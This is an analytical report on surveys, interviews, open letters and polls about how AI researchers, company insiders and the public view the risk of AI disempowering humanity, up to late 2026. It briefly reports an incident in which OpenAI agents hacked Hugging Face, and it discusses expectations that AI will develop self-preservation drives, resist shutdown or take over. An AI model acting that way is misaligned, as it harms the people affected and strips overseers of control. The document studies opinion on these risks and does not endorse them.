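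But an open question about someone's main concern records only one concern. Suppose Dana, a researcher, thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will eventually disempower humanity, but names disinformation as her main concern because every week she sees fake videos that have fooled people. The same views would put her among the 97 per cent in the University College London survey who gave another main concern, and among the 51 per cent in ESPAI who give catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance.

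ESPAI respondents also rank their worries much as Dana does. In the 2024 wave, 83 per cent thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 per cent said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. For powerful AI with badly set goals, the share was 46 per cent. Both surveys therefore suggest that most researchers worry more about other things than about losing control to AI. Karanam's conclusion does not follow from this, because people can also be concerned about things other than their greatest worry.

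AI Impacts also criticises the methods of the London survey, which had a response rate of 4 per cent. It objects that O'Donovan and colleagues chose whom to invite without clearly explaining the choice, and apparently excluded 20 per cent of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts runs the best-known rival survey, so it has an interest in making this comparison. Even if these flaws affected the 3 per cent figure, a figure several times higher could still be compatible with ESPAI's.

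### How the answer depends on whom one asks

People who work on AI safety give much higher probabilities of human extinction or permanent disempowerment than the average conference author. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety estimated the chance of either happening before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports still higher estimates from the audience of a public event at Harvard University, who answered a version of ESPAI's general question before the event began.

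| Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI conference authors, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI conference authors, 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard event audience | about 50% | 50.5% |

The safety leaders' question included a deadline, which should have lowered their answers, while the Harvard audience saw slightly different wording and chose from ranges instead of typing a number. But selection probably explains most of the differences between the groups' answers. People who think AI might end human control of the future have a reason to work on safety or attend a public event about it, while those who think this far-fetched usually do something else. Selection may also lower the estimates of conference authors, if some of the most worried people decide not to help build AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*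 (2026) describes the safety community as small and its premises as still contested. It also reports that the community's warnings had become much more urgent by November, so the February figures may already be too low for that group.

Other surveys of researchers like those in ESPAI have found lower estimates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 2 per cent chance that HLMI would be extremely bad, compared with 5 per cent in the 2016 ESPAI. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a forecasting tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute produced an estimate of about 3 per cent for human extinction from AI this century. That estimate excludes disempowerment, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with ESPAI.

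A panel of AI-risk specialists gave more alarming figures, but for a much lower standard of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Nearly all of the 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine were at companies that build the most advanced systems. IDM reports that they judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed over a million people, cost over $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so AI could cause a catastrophe by this definition without disempowering humanity.

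The panel considered some of the ways AI could outcompete people. Even assuming cost-effective safeguards, the experts gave five risks a greater than 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. These included inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. The answers suggest that experts take near-term economic displacement seriously, but don't show how many expect it.

### Tools or agents

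In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these differences. He asked 111 people with experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements about advanced AI, most based on objections researchers had raised in earlier interviews. He found two clusters of belief, one in which people think of AI as a tool that its users control and another in which they think of it as an agent that may escape control.

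Much of the disagreement is about whether advanced AI will have aims of its own. In Field's survey, 37 per cent of respondents agreed that future AI systems will be tools without their own goals, while 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. Just over a third agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Someone who thinks AI will be a tool without its own goals, and that we can always turn it off, has little reason to worry that it will seize power, however capable it becomes, but someone who expects it to resist being turned off might consider the same capability extremely dangerous.

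The 51 per cent figure comes closer than anything in ESPAI to measuring whether researchers expect a struggle for control. But it does not measure who they expect to win, because a system could try to preserve itself and fail.

Among all respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements (77 + 43 − 100 = 20). Holding both views is reasonable for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 2 per cent and often hears colleagues put it at 50 per cent.

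The least concerned respondents also knew least about the theory of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and self-preservation because these help with almost any goal. Field infers that safety advocates should begin by explaining such basic concepts, but his data can't show whether learning the concepts makes people worry or whether worried people seek them out.

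The sample is also small and partly drawn from Field's own contacts. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and about a tenth replied. He recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship he took part in. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The comparison between safety researchers and everyone else therefore depends on very few people, but the split between tool and agent views appeared across the whole sample.

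### A small poll after the incidents of 2026

All these surveys of AI researchers took place before July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked into the company Hugging Face. Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October, three months after that attack and a month after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7 per cent wanted to halt it temporarily. That is about 55 per cent in total, compared with the 34 per cent of ESPAI respondents who preferred a slower pace in 2024.

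More than four in ten respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing a catastrophe this century. That share is no higher than in the latest ESPAI, so the poll gives no sign that estimates of catastrophe rose after the incidents, though the questions differ. Respondents were more worried about self-improving AI. According to Playtech, 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that such an AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5 per cent expected AI to have good long-term effects on humanity, while 29 per cent expected bad ones. Asked to choose the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent picked malicious use by people, 28.2 per cent picked structural effects such as economic upheaval and the concentration of power, and fewer picked AI that pursues the wrong goals.

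With only 103 respondents, a figure near 50 per cent could be off by about 10 percentage points by chance. Cybernews also counted people who had only contributed to unreviewed papers, so its respondents may not be comparable to conference authors. The difference in support for slowing down is too large to be due to chance, but differences in the samples and questions may explain much of it. At most, the poll suggests that researchers became more willing to slow development after the incidents.

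### Disputes over the questions and the numbers

Critics accuse AI Impacts of leading its respondents. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said that many of the 2023 questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume HLMI will exist. This is a fair criticism of the question about five possible effects, which even someone who considers HLMI impossible has to answer. But the three wordings about extinction or disempowerment don't make that assumption, and their median answers are as high or higher.

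Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. He called such vague notions dangerous because they draw attention away from more urgent existing problems. The survey did cover such problems, and AI Impacts says that half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. But the higher median for the wording about control suggests that answers depend on how a question describes the danger. AI Impacts includes several wordings to check for such effects.

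Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions. If many other sceptics did the same, the answers would overstate researchers' concern. AI Impacts says that only about 15 per cent of people who look at the questions leave without answering any, and that many of them probably leave before the third page, where extinction first comes up. It also checked the answers of people who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no obvious reason to promote the issue. Their median was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the 2023 result, but it is weaker evidence about sceptics who never opened the survey.

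Some people may also type "5 per cent" when they mean "extremely unlikely". AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5, and that people who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. This reply is convincing for answers of 10 or 25 per cent, but answers of 1 per cent are harder to interpret, and AI Impacts accepts that many of these may stand for something far smaller.

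The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more fundamentally that nobody has a sound basis for such probabilities. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but there are no past cases of AI disempowering a species, and no tested theory predicts how often it would happen. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and AI Impacts does not require them to justify their numbers.

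AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, the survey disproves the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and AI Impacts thinks the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. The first reason is enough if the aim is to find out what researchers believe, whether or not those beliefs are well founded. The second is weaker. If researchers have no relevant evidence, averaging their guesses does not create any, and a government would be mistaken to treat 10 per cent as a measured risk.

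### How many expect it, and how many can't rule it out

Expecting AI to destroy or disempower humanity ordinarily means thinking it more likely than not, which is a probability above 50 per cent. In 2024, 26 per cent of ESPAI respondents gave a probability of at least 25 per cent. The share who gave more than 50 per cent can't be larger than that, and is probably much smaller, because the 26 per cent includes everyone who answered 25, 30 or 40. Another quarter answered between 10 and 25 per cent, so about half of the respondents thought the outcome a serious possibility, though most of that half still considered it unlikely. At least a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less.

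These shares describe only the researchers who replied, and only the extreme form of losing control. Many more researchers may expect economic displacement. Hardly any say that HLMI is impossible, and someone who thinks machines will do every task better and more cheaply has an obvious reason to expect employers to use them. But no large survey seems to have checked whether researchers draw that conclusion. Surveyors could ask researchers to suppose that HLMI has existed for twenty years, and then estimate what share of paid work people still do and how likely it is that people could still shut the machines down.

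## What people inside AI companies say in interviews, open letters and resignations

Surveys of conference authors probably include too few people from the companies that build the most advanced AI. Some well-informed insiders at these companies, including founders and chief scientists, have said under their own names in interviews, open letters or public resignations that they think people could lose control of AI. But insiders choose whether to speak, so even a large number of such statements can't show what share of their colleagues agree.

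### Interviews about AI that builds AI

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI taking over AI research, and reported the answers in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They had invited 182 people. Seven participants had written papers on AI-assisted research or the intelligence explosion, eight came from related conference workshops, and ten came through professional contacts or were recommended by earlier participants. Seven worked at frontier companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

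Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk from AI worse. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Only six people brought up the loss of jobs or human relevance, the concern closest to the idea that AI will outcompete people, though more might have agreed if asked.

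Only two participants clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. But in 16 interviews, participants expressed doubts that this would lead to explosive growth, for example because computing power or data would run short.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with the rare ideas that change a field. All the company researchers said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work, whereas many academics had given it little thought. The same student said, "I don't even think the majority of AI researchers even think about this problem." If that is right, most of the field cannot be privately expecting an intelligence explosion.

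Both groups had explanations for the difference. One company researcher said that people inside the labs had seen past arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. Others noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Academics can damage their reputations by taking the subject seriously, and one said that anyone who raised it might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". David Krueger, a co-author of the study, also says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most academics dismissed researchers focused on existential risk as "very fringe". Where people work therefore seems to influence what they think in both groups, and it isn't obvious which group is closer to being right.

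The interviews are also relevant to whether the public would find out in time. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The abstract gives a higher figure for internal use, 17 of 25, than the results section does.

Field and colleagues make no claim about what AI researchers in general believe. Their sample was not random, and 157 of the people they invited did not take part. They used Anthropic's Claude to classify participants' positions, and Field identified the themes alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would find the same ones. Krueger campaigns on the issue and told the L.A. Times, "We need to stop AI now."

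### Three open letters

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a number that later rose to 1,386. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let people control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

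The letter's signatories asked for the means to make a global slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. The L.A. Times overstated this when it wrote that they urged the government to coordinate one. They also did not need to think that loss of control was likely, since someone who put the chance at 5 per cent could reasonably call that a real risk.

The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list on GitHub, lists 1,134 signatories as of 28 July, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Almost half came from Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI and present their company as the more safety-minded of the two.

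Some signatories added comments that made stronger claims than the letter. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that the leading labs are close to building AI that outperforms the most capable humans by nearly any measure of intelligence. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Only 76 of the 1,171 signatories had left a comment by the end of July, so these claims can't be attributed to the rest.

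John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A worried engineer might learn nothing new about AI from the letter, but would learn that over a thousand people in the industry were willing to support such an effort.

In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be made a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) quotes it in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* The statement proposes no measures, so people who disagree completely about what to do can sign it.

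The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. This demand is much stronger than the one in *Pacing the Frontier*, but it doesn't mention extinction, and someone could support it while thinking superintelligence is a century away. None of the three statements requires a signatory to believe that AI will probably outcompete humans.

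### Jacob Coxon's resignation and the replies

Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

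The posts became famous for the claim that people building AI fear it could kill everyone, but Coxon also distinguished between his two former employers. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports his view that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake. At Anthropic, he said, people understood the risks but felt they had to race because someone less careful would otherwise get there first. If he is right about OpenAI, the fear is not near-universal in the industry. He was fairly hopeful about acting in time. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more viable, although he did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race.

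Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Alignment means making AI pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction above 10 per cent and wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to have one. His statement about the plan is more informative, because he is in a good position to know whether his own company has one, while the probability is a personal judgement that nobody can check.

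Hubinger gave his estimate for "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) repeated it as "this decade", which ends about six years earlier. Hubinger's reply supports Coxon's claim that people inside the companies believe AI could kill everyone, but doesn't show that they expect it to.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, gave a similar warning. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November, according to an introduction to his lectures, Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, without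 significant extra precautions. He hopes people will do better, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with a realistic response. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

### Palisade Research's filmed interviews

In late September the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at roughly 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

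Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most direct claim that AI could outcompete humanity. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports him saying that a superintelligence would be about as powerful as a god, that nobody knows how to control one, and that probably nobody would be in control of it. He concluded that people must not let this happen. His claim is about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, so it depends on a separate forecast that someone will.

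Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, is also alarmed, but he is less certain of the outcome than Kokotajlo. He said it is "anybody's guess" whether AI will lead to a cure for cancer, the loss of every job, or everyone's death.

Palisade acknowledges that its sample isn't representative. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* lists the caveats from the project's FAQ. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. It had filmed 22 interviews but published only 12. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. The only participant from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, who has led Palisade.

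### Amodei's call to slow down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and that companies should therefore slow development. According to the news agency ANI, he asked for independent evaluators based inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the independent evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

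In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slow response of political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Even if governments accepted the danger today, they might take too long to act.

Amodei also said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei could agree that the danger is serious without accepting Coxon's date or his account of what executives say in private, so paddo goes too far in inferring that the two men never disagreed about the facts, only about what to do.

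Irving and Amodei both accept that the danger is real, but Irving thinks Amodei asks for too little. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much the race is a coordination problem, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Amodei's approach makes more sense if a company that stops alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals.

Anthropic's conduct gives some reason to doubt that it would accept much restraint. It released a new model in September, as did OpenAI. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal law that he says Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, the government could halt a model's training only by proving an imminent risk in court, and each order would expire after 45 days. Amodei may sincerely believe in the danger and still want to limit the government's power over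 his company.

### Researchers who doubt the route, the date or the danger

Yann LeCun, who isn't worried about human extinction, still considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. If he is right, warnings based on the rapid progress of these models may be premature. But LeCun's company is developing an alternative, so he too has a commercial interest in his view.

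Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, also doubts that they are enough. In September 2026, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, he disputed the claim that OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, amounts to AGI. Despite his skepticism about the technology, he signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

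Klainerman gives a more detailed argument against an intelligence explosion. He accepts that AI can already improve parts of its own learning process, such as its training algorithms, but he thinks this is very different from a system that keeps improving itself without human help. He compares building such a system to creating life from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have made many of the components of a cell, but after seventy years they still can't make them work together as a living whole. He also argues that training pursues a goal set by people, and that no such goal would have led to the discovery of calculus or evolution. He therefore expects people to keep making the major advances in AI for the foreseeable future.

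The comparison with chemistry shows that making good components may leave the hardest step undone, but not that AI can't do that step. Even if Klainerman is right about scientific revolutions, most paid work doesn't require one. He himself expects machines to increasingly outperform people at tasks traditionally considered measures of intelligence. AI could therefore outcompete most workers without inventing anything like calculus. Mathematicians are also divided. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible.

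Others accept that AI will be powerful but expect people to keep it under control. Optimists told the L.A. Times that even the strongest AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world, which would make dangerous attempts easy to stop. They also said that many predicted disasters, such as the Y2K bug, never happened because people fixed the problems in time. But programmers knew the Y2K deadline years ahead and did the work before it, so the example is weak support for waiting.

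Not everyone who resigns over safety fears extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought the industry wasn't being nearly careful enough. Yet the blogger thezvi describes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as not that worried about existential risk. Counting every such resignation as support for Coxon's claim would exaggerate how many insiders agree with it.

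### Reasons to discount what insiders say

Some sceptics see the warnings as advertising, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Others suspect that the biggest companies want regulation that would keep out new competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, so their staff benefit financially if their technology seems powerful. Reuters reported that Anthropic plans to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but such a warning is weak evidence of sincerity, since companies routinely list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

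Advertising is a poor explanation for statements that went against the speaker's interests. Coxon left the industry. When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he risked millions of dollars in equity by refusing to promise not to criticise the company, according to Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. It is also hard to see what Anthropic gains when the head of its alignment research says that it has no plan. These sacrifices are good evidence that the speakers mean what they say, but they could still be wrong. Critics also have reputations to protect after they leave. Kokotajlo now runs an organisation known for forecasting an intelligence explosion, so changing his mind would be embarrassing.

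Insiders also have reasons to say less than they believe. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* reported in March 2024 that staff at leading labs had privately shared their concerns with people writing a report for the US State Department. Many thought they would lose their influence over future decisions if they went public. Speaking out seems to have become easier since then, but it may still be risky. In July 2026, 267 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously, even though some of the most senior people in the industry had signed under their own names.

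Employees who aren't worried have even less reason to speak publicly, since they have no concerns to resign over and newspapers would be unlikely to report their views. This probably makes alarm look more common among staff than it is, while fear of the consequences of speaking out makes it look less common. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind also told Palisade's viewers to distrust what she says because the lab pays her.

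The best evidence of what insiders say off the record is about whether advanced AI will be built. The journalist Jasmine Sun has had long, confidential conversations with researchers at the leading labs, according to a summary by Qureshi. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Sun said that many people in the industry believe somebody will build AGI and superintelligence whatever anyone else does. This supports the claim that many insiders expect such AI, but the belief is also convenient, because an engineer who thinks someone else would build it anyway has less reason to feel responsible for helping.

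A confidential survey of staff could better show how common these views are. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, is running one for employees of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It plans to verify that respondents work there while keeping their answers anonymous. The survey's results could still overstate concern, because people with no worries about their employer have little reason to respond to a whistleblowing organisation.

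## Public polls: what people expect from advanced AI and what they fear

By autumn 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters they were concerned AI could threaten human survival. But just over half were more afraid of people misusing AI than of AI acting by itself, and hardly any named AI as the main reason for their vote in the November midterm elections. Whether the public already accepts that AI will outcompete humans depends on which of these answers counts as acceptance.

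### Whether people expect AI to surpass them

In late October 2025, the polling company YouGov interviewed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that 61 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely that AI will keep improving but "will never surpass human intelligence". The public seems far more sceptical than AI researchers, hardly any of whom say that machines will never do every task better than people. But respondents also called some very different statements likely. The table combines Android Central's figures with two from the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

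| Statement | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|
| AI will improve but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can no longer control it | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

If everyone rated all four statements, at least 24 per cent thought it likely both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that people will lose control of it (61 + 63 − 100 = 24). These views aren't strictly contradictory, because people can lose control of something less intelligent than they are, such as a computer virus. Someone who is unsure may also call two incompatible futures "somewhat likely". But a journalist could report from the first row that most Americans doubt AI will surpass us, or from the second that most expect it to match us at every intellectual task. Many respondents probably had no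 settled expectation before YouGov asked.

In mid-2026, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* asked Americans whether AI was better or worse at thinking than various public figures, and than themselves. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only person in the poll for whom more people said AI was worse than said it was better. So when Americans compared AI with themselves, at least as many said it was better as said it was worse.

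Pollsters have also asked what would happen if someone built a much more capable system. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61 per cent believed humans would keep little or no control over such a system. Of the questions in these polls, this is the closest to whether AI would overpower people, but a respondent could give that answer and still think nobody will ever build such a system.

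### When, and with what effect on jobs

Few polls ask the public when they expect advances in AI to happen, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts many of its forecasting questions to about 1,400 members of the public as well as to experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public expects less progress than the experts do on most of these questions. The institute weights the public sample to resemble the US population, but the sample consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier studies, so they may have thought about AI more than most people have.

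Even these answers depend on the wording of the questions. One LEAP question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. A commenter on titotal's post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objected that even the slow scenario assumes extremely fast progress. If so, someone who expects AI to improve only a little has no scenario that fits, and may appear to expect more than they do.

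Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) compared the public's forecasts with those of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers and unusually accurate forecasters. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. But the median forecasts were for annual economic growth of 2.5 per cent and a small fall in the share of people in the labour force, which demographic change could explain. A typical member of the public therefore doesn't expect AI to push large numbers of people out of the workforce by 2030.

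This does not necessarily conflict with a poll that Quinnipiac University (2026) published in March, in which 70 per cent said advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities. Quinnipiac did not ask how many jobs would go, or by when, so the 70 per cent could include both people who expect a few per cent of jobs to disappear by 2040 and people who expect nearly all of them to disappear by 2030.

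People also seem much more likely to expect AI to outcompete workers in general than to outcompete them personally. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) reported that Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, but that workers did not expect to lose their own.

### What people fear

Several pollsters asked Americans about the dangers of AI in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the 8th. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate.

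Together these make 63 per cent, which the newspaper rounds up to "about two-thirds". But the three answers may reflect very different beliefs. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent might well call it moderate, and only the 17 per cent clearly expected the outcome. Even that share is probably larger than the share of AI researchers who expect it. Only 26 per cent of respondents to the latest ESPAI gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 25 per cent chance, and far fewer probably thought it almost certain.

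Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of 1,202 adults, conducted between 24 and 27 September. It found that 73 per cent were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14 per cent were not so concerned, and 11 per cent were not concerned at all. People can worry about a threat without thinking it likely, and the words "could potentially" make it easier to express concern, since respondents need only think the threat is possible.

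Asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent of the same respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar result from a poll of 2,051 adults taken between 16 and 18 September. Most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use it for harm. AI researchers also tend to put misuse ahead of loss of control. Someone who mainly fears terrorists using chatbots would be counted in the poll as worried about AI, but may have no opinion on whether AI will outcompete humanity.

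People's worries about AI extend beyond being killed or losing their jobs. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults, and about half said that wider use of AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming meaningful relationships. When YouGov (2025) let people choose any number of words to describe how they felt about advances in AI, 54 per cent chose "cautious", 47 per cent "concerned" and 44 per cent "skeptical". "Skeptical" is ambiguous, because it could mean doubting that AI is safe or doubting that it works.

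### Whether the summer of 2026 changed opinion

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in September Coxon resigned and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. The best way to tell whether these events changed public opinion is to compare answers to the same question before and after. Only two of the questions covered here allow this comparison, and the answers to both changed little.

Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53 per cent said more harm and 34 per cent more good, which the university describes as little changed from March. Reuters and Ipsos have asked about AI's current effect on society since March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* reports that 39 per cent called the effect negative in the poll that ended on 20 September,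 the highest share so far and up from 36 per cent in August. The September poll included 1,277 people, so the three-point difference could easily be due to chance. The August poll also took place after the attack on Hugging Face, so comparing the two mainly tests the effect of September's warnings.

Opinion on the speed of AI development doesn't seem to have changed much either, though the two polls used different questions. YouGov (2026) found in late May and early June that 65 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an autumn poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

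The totals may hide a widening gap between the parties. In YouGov's poll, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about half of Republicans. President Trump had spent September dismissing the danger, which may have reassured his supporters. But the two polls used different samples and wordings, so the gap may not have widened.

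Opinion shifted more before the summer. The share of respondents who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. SmarterArticles reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose in Pew's surveys from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent by mid-2026. Concern seems to have grown steadily over years rather than suddenly in response to an alarming event.

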